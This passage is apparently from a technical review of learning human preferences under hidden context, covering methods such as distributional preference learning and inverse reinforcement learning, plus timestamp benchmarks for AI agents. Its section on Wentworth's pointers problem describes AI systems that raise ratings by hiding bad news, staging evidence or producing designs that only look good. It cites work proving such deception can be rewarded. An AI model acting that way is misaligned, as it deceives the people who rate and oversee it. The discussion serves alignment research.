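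The categorical version divides the scale into evenly spaced values, ten in the experiments, and gives each item a probability for each value. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the chance that a beats b, with ties counting as half. This version can represent two opposed groups as two peaks, which a normal distribution cannot do.

To summarize how much is missing from a whole data set, DPL uses

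r² = (variance of the items' means) / (variance of the items' means + average variance within an item).

An r² of 1 would mean the visible features account for all the variation in value. In the model, the remaining share, 1 − r², is due to hidden context.

The first test used artificial items numbered from 0 to 1, with *z* decided by a coin flip. An item below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An item a at 0.8 or above was worth 2a on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value was still a. Expected utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda count, worked out from its definition, reaches almost 0.9 just below the cutoff and then drops to 0.45. Even the item at 1.0 has a count of 0.55, the same as the item at 0.45. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, as the theory predicts. DPL gave wide distributions to the items above 0.8, whose values depended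 on the coin.

DPL would not solve the problem with the aid notice. Theorem 3.4 applies to any learner that uses only comparisons, so DPL's means may not match expected utility either. With two items and a 20 percent win rate, the mean-and-variance version puts the notice's mean 0.84 combined standard deviations below the other content's. Given enough different comparisons, however, DPL can flag the notice as an item whose value depends on something unrecorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers then look at the flagged items themselves.

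### Mixed instructions in a chatbot data set

The main experiment, from 2023, used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer for half of the data and the more harmful answer for the other half. When developers pool the halves, the instruction each rater followed becomes hidden context.

In the original data, raters judging harm mostly saw questions written to provoke bad behavior, so a reward model could guess from the question which standard the rater had used. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them 63 percent of the time. The experiment is a deliberately severe case, so the size of its effects may not carry over to ordinary pooled data.

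The reward models were built on Llama-2-7B, a small language model by later standards. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two mixed. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53, and 0.41, so both versions detected the mixing. But an r² of 0.53 came from the mixed data in the first version and from the harmlessness data alone in the second, so no particular value shows that a data set has a problem. Developers have to compare data sets using the same version.

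The researchers then scored 187 pairs of answers, with one safe and one harmful answer in each pair. For harmless questions, they also checked how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Training labels | Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
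| Mixed | Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mixed | Mean-and-variance DPL | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mixed | Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Mixed | Categorical DPL | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Mixed | Categorical DPL, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse rule, which scores an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, reduced the failures. For example, suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The safe answer scores higher under the rule because its 1st percentile is roughly 0, while the harmful answer's is about −1.3. In the experiment, the risk-averse categorical version of DPL ranked the harmful answer first in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary reward model. Without the rule, learning distributions did not help, and both versions of DPL ranked the harmful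 answer first more often than the ordinary reward model did.

Risk aversion suits this case because the chatbot should avoid an answer that is bad by either standard, but it would be the wrong rule for the aid notice. The low end of the notice's distribution is the −1 for high-income students, so a risk-averse chatbot would leave the notice out, as the ordinary one does. High variance shows only that an item's value depends on something unrecorded. The missing fact determines whether to avoid the item, show it to some people or show it to everyone.

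### Inferring the kind of person

If a company can link several comparisons to the same person, it can repeat a question to check whether students in the minority answer the same way again. With an 80/20 split, two students picked at random would disagree about the notice 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues showed that the gap between this rate and the rate at which students contradict themselves measures exactly how much of the disagreement is persistent.

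They connect the result to what the developer should do next. If the disagreement is noise, the developer should average it away. If it is persistent, the system should adapt to each person, and if many raters have no preference, it should ask more or abstain. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous forced choices chose the right response at close to the chance rate. Combining repeated questions with an option to abstain made it possible to identify the right response.

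In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) used linked comparisons to infer the hidden context. A neural network called the encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and produces a probability distribution over *z*, which here is a list of numbers with no preset meaning. The reward model then scores an answer from the answer itself and a value of *z* drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's picks and penalizes distributions of *z* that are far from a standard starting distribution. The penalty keeps the encoder from producing an overly detailed profile from a few comparisons.

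In one test, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. On the comparisons where they disagreed, a Bradley–Terry reward model was right 63 percent of the time, DPL 71 percent and the new method 100 percent. The Bradley–Terry model was right on 95 percent of all comparisons even though it could not adapt to the user, so high overall accuracy can hide failure on the disputed ones.

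The other tests used real chatbot answers, with simulated users who each cared about a different quality. Accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent with two users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones, and from 53 to 61 percent with four users. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so these figures measure accuracy only on disputed cases.

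The method assumes that a person's context stays the same across comparisons and that earlier comparisons reveal it. A student's earlier preference for an answer about application fee waivers is a clue to their income, but a choice between two essay topics may reveal nothing. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues had the system choose the comparisons that would reveal the most about *z*, which halved the number it needed to reach the same performance.

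Inferring a person's type does not solve the problem of scale. Poddar and colleagues found that raw scores could differ greatly in size between types, because comparisons carry no information about scale. To fix this, they replaced an item's raw score with its average probability of beating other items for that type of person, which is a Borda count within the type. This works when the chatbot knows which type it is serving and can show the notice only to low-income students. But if the company needs a single page for everyone and averages these scores over the types, it gets the original 0.35 and 0.65 again.

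### Keeping a set of reward models

DPL also discards information about who holds which preference. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, illustrate this problem using sequences of states that two groups value differently. Similarly, suppose a college website has room for two notices, and half of the students value each notice highly while the other half do not value it at all. DPL gives both notices the same distribution whether the same students value both or each half values a different one. But in the first case half of the students get nothing from the page, while in the second everyone gets something.

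Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues keep a set of complete reward models (or policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions), so that each can represent one group's preferences throughout. They treat every comparison as a separate goal, which a candidate model or policy meets if it ranks the two items correctly. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other meets all the same goals and at least one more. They proved that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, provided everyone in a group ranks the items identically and nobody makes mistakes.

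To find such candidates, they start with a random collection and go through the comparisons one at a time in random order. At each comparison, they keep only the candidates that get it right, or all of them if none does. The last candidate left joins the next generation. After many rounds, each with a new random order, they make small random changes to the survivors and repeat. In about a fifth of the rounds, the first comparison involving the aid notice would come from a low-income student and eliminate every remaining candidate that ranks the notice too low. Part of the set can therefore keep a minority's preferences instead of averaging them with everyone else's.

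On the same 187 pairs of chatbot answers, the average score across the set was higher for the harmful answer 17.6 percent of the time. A cautious rule that used the 10th percentile of the scores lowered this to 15.0 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for risk-averse categorical DPL. The Pareto method's advantages are that it does well without the cautious rule and yields reward models a system can assign to particular people, though the system needs a few comparisons from each person to do so. The method also makes the demanding assumption that raters make no errors, since a careless pick can prevent it from eliminating a candidate that represents nobody.

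### Choosing the best of three

A company that gets only one answer from each person can ask them to choose among three items instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024, revised 2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one pairwise choice per person does not reveal how preferences are spread across the population, even with infinitely many people, but one choice among three items can reveal it.

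Suppose a chatbot can give an answer about financial aid, an answer about study-abroad trips, or a general answer that falls halfway between them. Half of the students strongly prefer aid and half prefer trips just as strongly. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, just as it would if all the students were indifferent. With three answers to choose from, indifferent students pick each one a third of the time. If each divided student rates the general answer 2 points below their favorite and 2 points above the remaining answer on the Bradley–Terry scale, the group picks the aid answer 44 percent of the time, the trips answer 44 percent and the general answer only 12 percent.

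The proof that three options are enough relies on several assumptions. A person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the randomness in choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to three or more items. The items must vary enough along every feature, and people's weights must be independent of the items they see. The last assumption would often fail for a college chatbot, because students who need aid ask more questions about aid.

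Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per user. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposites from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent, but lowered it slightly for the third personality, from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. Training with known personalities and plenty of data gave 71 to 77 percent accuracy. So although the spread can be recovered in principle, these tests did not recover it well.

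Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved a related result about correlations, such as whether people who like one item tend to dislike another. If the values people place on all the items jointly follow a normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise data, but only one fits people's choices of the best of three items. In simulations with strong correlations and no item better on average, a model trained on pairs predicted new choices no better than chance, while one trained on triples was right 79 percent of the time.

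The gains on real data about sushi, jokes and movies were modest. The model trained on triples usually did no better than a standard model without correlations, partly because many items were more popular than others. But the correlations changed the recommendations. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model chose fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The model trained on triples replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. The same reasoning could support including the aid notice on a college website with room for two items.

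These results only partly overcome the pairwise limit. Three-way choices show how strong a preference is by how consistently people pick the same item despite random noise. Differences of 10 and 20 both make the choice practically certain, so telling them apart would take an enormous amount of data. In the noise-free setting of Theorem 3.4, a student who gains 2 from the notice and one who gains 20 pick the same item from any three if they rank the items in the same order. Best-of-three data can show that a population is divided, but a pick still doesn't measure how much the grant would change a student's life.

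Another approach uses the strength of each preference directly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adds to DPO a margin for preference strength and a learned measure of how uncertain people's choices are on each question. It also works out when known margins are enough to determine that measure. The method still needs a source for the strengths, however, and if raters report them, the problems of exaggeration and differing scales return.

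### Learning from recorded context

If the company records each student's income, it doesn't need to infer it from choices. It could then show the notice only to the students who gain from it, which would raise the average benefit from 3.2 to 4. A reward model can take such a fact as an input, as later sections discuss, but students with the same income still differ. For example, some low-income students may already know about the grant.

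*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) addresses both kinds of variation with a model that uses the features of each recorded context to predict a separate distribution of preferences for it. The model samples many sets of preferences from that distribution and computes what a person with each set would choose. Training adjusts the model until the predicted share of people choosing each option matches the observed share. The model can then predict the distribution in contexts that were not in its training data.

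They tested the method in a simulated ridesharing service, where drivers may ignore the recommended route and arrive earlier or later than the platform expected. The platform used the predicted preferences to match drivers with riders. Error was the squared difference between the expected cost of the matches under the drivers' true preferences and under the predicted ones. Average error was 1.6 to 25 times lower than with other methods that took risk into account. It was also 2.4 to 114 times lower than with a method that knew the drivers' true average preferences but ignored their spread, so even a perfect estimate of the average was a poor basis for decisions in this setting.

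The method assumes that the relevant context is in the records and that the developer has observed many choices in each context. It also assumes that people choose the option they most prefer. All the evidence comes from simulated drivers who behaved this way.

Nowak cites the Borda result as a reason to build recorded context into the model for humanitarian aid. AllotNet combines eight simple sets of priorities and weights each set using facts about the participant. It recovered most of the structure that Nowak had planted in 5.6 million simulated sessions, but nobody has yet trained it on real judgments. A real study would also have to record the right facts about its participants. If income matters and the questionnaire covers only language and region, the model will average over income within each region, and a poor minority there can lose out as the students did.

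## Choices made by people who know more or less than the learner

A man who wants noodles walks down a long street to a noodle shop, wrongly believing it is open, and then eats at a vegetarian cafe nearby. A learner that counts meals records a preference for the cafe. A learner that also has a map and the shops' opening hours, but assumes the man knew the shop was closed, may also infer that he likes long walks, because he didn't take the direct route to the cafe.

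In this case, the learner knows that the shop is closed and the man doesn't, so the hidden context *z* is his belief. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone wants from their actions, and most methods for it assume that people choose the best action apart from random slips. False beliefs, however, can cause systematic errors. If a hundred customers read the same outdated sign, they all make the same mistake, and averaging over them does not remove it.

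### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a method that infers what people believe and what they want together. It describes a person by five unknowns: how much they value each restaurant, which places they believe are open, whether and in what way they are prone to temptation, how strong that tendency is, and how random their choices are. For any setting of the five, the probability that the person takes a given step of a walk is proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where α is low for erratic people and high for consistent ones. The expected utility is calculated from the person's own beliefs, not the facts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each setting given the observed walk.

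A small example shows why beliefs and preferences have to be inferred together. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether the man prefers noodles or the cafe and, independently, even odds on whether he thinks the noodle shop is open. A person who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open walks past it 90 percent of the time. Anyone else goes that way 10 percent of the time, by chance. After seeing the walk, the learner's probability that he prefers noodles is

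(0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30, or 83 percent.

If the learner instead assumes that he knew the shop was closed, the walk is equally unlikely whichever food he prefers, so the probability stays at 50 percent. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. The detour suggested that the walker liked noodles when he probably believed the shop was open, and otherwise it gave no information about whether he liked them.

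The method also covers a common kind of inconsistency. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting accounts for this by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes the $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110.

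Someone who discounts in this way may set out for the vegetarian cafe, pass a donut store, and give in. Someone else with the same tastes may foresee this and take a longer route to avoid the donuts. In the researchers' map, that route also passes the noodle shop. The same walk could therefore come from foresight about the donuts or a false belief about the noodle shop, and the method gives each explanation a probability.

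Because the walkers were imaginary, Evans and colleagues could not check the model against the walkers' true preferences. They compared it with human judges instead, assuming that people are good at reading each other in everyday situations. In the first experiment, 120 people saw signs that the walker preferred the vegetarian cafe and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker either gave in to temptation or avoided it.

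In the second experiment, the judges had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the walk that ended in donuts and 40 for the detour. The model and the judges had the same three leading explanations for each walk, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. Temptation explains a walk only if the walker prefers the cafe to the donuts, but not so strongly that the donuts don't tempt them, so it fits fewer combinations of tastes.

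In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks by the same person, two ending at a donut shop and one at a cafe. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants thought so too. With a margin of error of 7 points, the human figure does not establish that most people would infer a preference for the cafe. But it is far from the preference for donuts that counting meals would suggest, and that a version of the model without temptation inferred.

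These results show that the model's inferences are much like those of bystanders, who can be wrong. The method is also limited to the explanations its designers included. If the man had walked to the noodle shop to meet a friend, the model could still attribute his walk only to hunger, temptation, false belief or chance.

### When uncertainty helps

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proved that a chooser's ignorance can make their preferences easier to infer. In one of its examples, an official decides whether to quarantine a traveler during an outbreak. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs personal freedom against public health. No official would quarantine a traveler after a perfectly accurate test came back negative, so the decision in that case reveals nothing about the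 official.

The main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. A single number is enough because only the relative size of the losses affects the decision. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so treating is at least as good whenever q is at least c. The doctor's preference is therefore the threshold c, which the learner has to find.

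A doctor with c = 0.1 regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while a doctor with c = 0.3 regards it as about 2.3 times as bad. Both doctors treat every patient who is certainly having a heart attack and no patient who certainly isn't. If a patient has a 20 percent risk, only the first doctor treats them.

Laidlaw and Russell also worked out how many decisions the learner needs. To estimate c to within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing, it is enough to observe

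ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, then p is 1, and 74 decisions give an estimate within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no amount of data is enough. No other method could do better by more than a constant factor.

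The same reasoning solves part of the problem with the college-aid notice. A student who gained 2 units from the notice and one who gained 20 made the same choice, so their choices did not show how much was at stake. Suppose the students are unsure whether they qualify for the grant, and reading the notice costs 1 unit if they don't. The student who would gain 2 should read it only if the chance of qualifying is above 1 in 3, while the student who would gain 20 should read it if the chance is above 1 in 21. An observer who saw the odds at which each student starts reading could work out that student's ratio of gain to loss, but still could not put the two students on a common scale.

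The proof depends on strong assumptions. The learner must see everything the doctor sees and know the risk it implies. The doctor must also judge risks correctly and minimize expected cost, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people often don't. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.2 believes every risk is twice as high as it is. This doctor treats patients whose true risk is 10 percent or more, so the learner concludes that c is 0.1. That would mean the doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually regards it as four times as bad. Uncertainty helps the learner when the chooser judges the odds accurately, which the man on his way to the noodle shop did not.

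The result extends to a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the learner knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, it can recompute each patient's risk from those two measurements and find the threshold with the same number of decisions. If it doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the number of decisions it needs can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires a further technical condition. The learner can also estimate a separate threshold for each group of patients. A higher threshold for uninsured patients, for example, would show that the doctor weighed the same mistakes differently for them.

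People's knowledge also changes as they make choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a moviegoer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best option. The observer can then find that option by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others, because a person who ends up watching only thrillers makes the same choices whether they find comedies almost as good or unbearable.

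The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer can then recover the values of all the options, apart from a constant that the observer has to fix, by counting how often the person makes each choice. If the person occasionally picks a comedy, for example, they value comedies only slightly less than what they usually pick. This works only if the observer knows how random the person's choices are and the randomness has the assumed form, so the observer can't safely interpret every odd choice this way.

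### An observation missing from the record

Laidlaw and Russell's learner has the same information as the doctor, but hospital records often leave out things the doctor saw at the bedside. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the data set omits blood pressure. An ordinary learner concludes that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25 percent of the time.

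The records fit that conclusion and the true explanation equally well. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts who act nearly optimally, and ask how much missing information would make their decisions look optimal. The method estimates how much the missing facts must have mattered and where in the decision process, but it does not recover the facts themselves.

The method works in two stages. It first fits one reward function to all the episodes (an episode might be one patient's hospital stay), using only the recorded information. It then freezes this function and gives each episode n its own adjustment z_n, which can raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular situations. It looks for the smallest adjustments that bring the predicted actions into line with the real ones. Because the shared function is fixed, the adjustments have to account for whatever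 it left unexplained.

Benac and colleagues add each adjustment z_n directly to the reward, through a fixed set of smooth bumps centered on different situations. An adjustment of 2 at the center of a bump changes the reward there by 2. If the method could rescale adjustments freely, their size would be meaningless, because it could make every z_n tiny and multiply it by a huge number later. The method counts each adjustment once per episode, however many decisions it affects.

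The first tests of the method used simulated travelers who cross a square map. In the simplest task, the traveler walks to the center and then turns left or right according to a coin flip that the learner cannot see. The other two tasks add a second turn, which is decided by the same coin flip in one task and by a separate flip in the other. For each task, the learner saw only the traveler's positions and moves in 500 journeys. The accuracy figures in the table cover only the areas where the coin flips mattered.

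| Task | Possible routes | Accuracy, ordinary method | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One turn | 2 | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two turns, one coin flip | 2 | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two turns, two coin flips | 4 | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |

Outside those areas, the ordinary method was already at least 99.6 percent accurate, so its errors were concentrated where the hidden fact affected the choice. The adjustments were concentrated there too, and their size varied with the number of hidden coin flips, not the number of turns. They formed two distinct groups in the first two tasks and four in the third, matching the possible routes.

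The high accuracy after adjustment is limited evidence for the method, because the method fits each adjustment to the same journey it then explains. It could not have predicted which way a new traveler would turn. The size of the adjustments is better evidence, because it grew with the amount of missing information. It also did so in a simulator of cancer treatment, where the average size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

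They then used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. When the learner knew only how much time had passed, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding measurements that did little to predict treatment barely changed it (13.56), but adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.63. The adjustment therefore depended on how relevant the missing measurements were, not how many there were. The remaining 5.63 could reflect things doctors noticed but nobody wrote down.

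Doctors may also treat identical patients differently because their habits differ. The method attributes such differences to a missing observation, because it assumes that everyone is nearly optimal and shares one reward function. An ordinary learner makes the opposite mistake and treats a choice made for a good reason as an error. The records can't show which explanation is right, but the method identifies the decisions that the records explain worst, and a hospital could ask its doctors about those.

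### Facts that nobody in the exchange can see

Sometimes neither the learner nor the judge knows the fact, as with the date on a carton in a photograph. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of those worlds has a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about equal to one with no genocide, despite strongly preferring the one without.

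A few of the pictures might show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, and the person would rank those worlds low. The system could then infer that the person wants to keep mass graves out of the news. Showing more pictures would not reliably fix this, because to choose the right ones, the system would already have to know that genocide matters to the person.

In Wentworth's description of the problem, X stands for all the variables in a person's model of the world, and u(X) is how good the world is by that person's values. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them, as with another person's happiness. The person can therefore act only on an estimate, E[u(X)], the expected value of u(X) given what they have seen, but they want u(X) itself to be high. A system that aims for a good ranking raises the estimate, and one way to do that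 is to hide bad news. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that training on raters with only a partial view can reward looking good over being good.

An alternative is to ask the person to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. Wentworth gives three reasons why this can fail. The person may be unable to work out all the consequences of an action. Their model of the world may be wrong. Or the action may involve something missing from their model, as it would if a medieval farmer were asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering.

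Observing the person's choices does not solve the problem either. Write o for what the person observes and a for what they do, and define

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, a].

This new function depends only on observations and actions, but it leads to the same choices as u. A learner that has seen only choices can therefore always explain them without mentioning the hidden fact. This becomes dangerous when the learner applies its explanation to new situations. For example, a parent may want their child to be happy and use photographs of the child smiling as evidence. A system might learn from the parent's choices that the parent likes to see such photographs, and then stage the smiles.

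Wentworth's later example of a plaque on a spacecraft suggests that people care about the real state of the world, not just their impression of it. Some readers of Wentworth's post had doubted this. People might want their friends to be truly happy only because a pretense is likely to come out, which would be upsetting later. In the example, someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque that will leave the solar system, and a worker removes it just before launch. The buyer will never find out, but did not get what they paid for. A person who cared only about future impressions would be just as happy to buy a plaque that was secretly blank. The collector Ana is in the same position as the buyer if a forger fools her for life.

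Another reply was that AI systems already understand what people mean. Someone can ask a chatbot about happiness without specifying which variables in its network correspond to happiness. This reply addresses part of the problem well, and it has become stronger as language models have improved. But a system can have a concept that its training does not reward. Suppose engineers press a button to reward a system whenever it produces a promising design for a fusion reactor. The system may understand that they want a safe reactor, but they will also reward an unsafe design that looks promising if they miss its dangers.

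A different problem arises when the thing a person cares about does not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. For most people, such a mistaken belief would do little harm, since a system could satisfy the preference by lighting some incense. It is more serious for someone whose ideas about honesty and family duty all rest on keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy. In Sen's terms, those judgments are non-basic, and learning that there are no ghosts would undermine them. The person may not know what to put in their place and may not trust their own first reaction, so a system that predicted that reaction and acted on it would not be doing what the person wanted.

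Depression is a more realistic case. Many people think of it as a single condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, as when poor sleep causes fatigue and fatigue lowers mood. An AI system might model every symptom and every link between them without having a variable for depression itself. If a patient asks the system to cure their depression, it should not aim to convince them that they are cured, or replace its detailed knowledge with the patient's rougher picture.

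Abram Demski's earlier posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem. According to a later review of Wentworth's post, Demski argued that a system should use a person's starting beliefs as well as their values. Otherwise a plan could serve the person's values perfectly and still look reckless to them, because it relied on beliefs they had no reason to accept. Human beliefs are often badly wrong, but the system could use the beliefs people would endorse after reflection, including beliefs about whom to trust. A patient may reasonably think that an experienced psychiatrist can judge their depression better than they can. By the same standard, a system is good if the patient has reason to think its estimates are accurate. Agreement with the patient's own estimate would be a worse test, because a system could pass it by fooling the patient.

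The reviewer notes that it is not obvious how this approach could lead to better decisions if the system starts from the same beliefs as the person. The reviewer answers that the system can observe and compute things the person cannot. An assistant that shares the hungry man's taste for noodles and his general beliefs about shops can still help him by looking up whether this one is open.

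## The same question asked a minute or a month later

An assistant that looks up whether a noodle shop is open learns the answer only for that moment. If the customer asks again a minute later, the assistant can repeat what it found, but a month later it should look again. The customer uses the same words both times, so the hidden context *z* is the time that has passed.

### Dates that change facts and dates that change tastes

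The facts can change with the date, as when a share price moves after an investor has looked at it, while the investor's rule, such as "buy below $100", stays the same. The taste itself can also change with the date. Someone may like apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, although the fruit is the same.

In the notation u(a, z), the investor's *z* is the price. The date is only evidence about the price, so an investor who knows today's price doesn't need the date. For the person eating fruit, *z* is the day itself, and no information about the fruit can replace it.

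When facts change, a learner has to record when it observed each fact and estimate how fast the fact changes. *ERRAND* (2026), which deals with keeping an AI agent's stored notes up to date, gives a formula for the probability that a recorded fact no longer holds. Suppose a fact switches from true to false at rate λ and back again at rate μ. If a check has just found it true, the probability that it is false after a further time Δ is

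λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)Δ)).

For example, suppose guests book a free hotel room at a rate of 0.3 per hour, and a booked room becomes free again at a rate of 0.1 per hour. A room listed as free has a 1.5 percent chance of being taken three minutes later and a 52 percent chance three hours later. By three days, the chance has leveled off at 75 percent.

The time of the observation also helps to diagnose mistakes. *ChurnBench* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a freshness error if it was right when the system retrieved the facts behind it, and as a reasoning error if it was already wrong then. Distinguishing the two requires logging retrieval times.

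When tastes change, the learner has to record when the person made each choice. Suppose someone chooses apples on weekdays and oranges on weekends. If the learner doesn't record the day, five apples and two oranges a week look like a mild preference for apples with some noise. The learner would then recommend apples every day, even on weekends, when the person wants oranges.

Even knowing the day may not be enough to infer the preference. Someone who eats apples from Monday to Friday and an orange on Saturday may like oranges at weekends, or may just be tired of apples. To tell these apart, the learner needs to know what the person ate recently and to see a week in which the two explanations predict different choices. If the shop had only oranges from Monday to Friday and both fruits on Saturday, someone who was tired of oranges would choose an apple on Saturday, while someone who likes oranges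 at weekends would choose another orange.

Asking people in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can be wrong about what they will want tomorrow. A learner should therefore record whether an answer was a choice or a forecast. Some people also want to be free to follow their moods, so a system that ordered them oranges every Saturday could annoy them even if it predicted the fruit correctly.

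A long break in a conversation can signal either kind of change. *TIME* (2026) treats elapsed time as "an observable proxy for latent context change", a change that may invalidate earlier assumptions and alter what a reply has to do.

### When people want the assistant to look again

*Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TicToc, a test of whether AI assistants consider elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. Their follow-up, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026), expanded the test to 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to live share prices. In each conversation, the assistant has already used a tool, such as a price feed or a booking system, and the user then asks something that depends on the result.

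Some users repeat an earlier question or ask the assistant to compare two items it looked up separately. Others ask whether a booking went through, or retry a request that failed earlier and might now succeed. GPT-4o wrote the conversations and was instructed to keep words such as "still" out of the final message, so that the wording would not hint at how much time had passed. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed unsuitable conversations.

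Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before the final question. The waits depend on how fast the facts change, and the table gives their averages.

| How fast the facts change | Example | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
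| Quickly | Live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

This gives 5,592 samples. Students and paid crowd workers judged whether the assistant should answer directly or look again, and at least five people judged each sample. They could also say they were unsure but leaned one way.

The researchers threw out surveys in which a rater repeatedly wanted a new look-up after a short wait but not after a long one. This filter makes sense for facts that go stale, but it would be wrong for tastes, because someone who wants oranges on Saturday wants them again seven days later.

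After the researchers removed the ambiguous samples, 3,016 remained. According to *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, people preferred a new look-up in 1,112 of them and a direct answer in 1,904. An assistant that never looked anything up would therefore agree with people 63 percent of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used a normalized alignment rate, which averages two shares:

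½ × (share of look-up samples in which the model looks again + share of direct-answer samples in which it answers directly).

An assistant that never looks again gets 0 percent on the first share and 100 percent on the second, for a score of 50 percent. One that always looks again also scores 50 percent, and one that guesses scores 50 percent on average. A score of 65 percent means the assistant looks again 30 percentage points more often when people want it to than when they don't, for example 70 percent of the time compared with 40 percent.

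### What timestamps changed

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical to the model. It can beat chance only by using other clues, such as the topic. The 2025 version of the test covered 12 models and 34 scenarios. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 60 percent, and most models scored only slightly above 50. The 18 models in the expanded test also scored close to chance.

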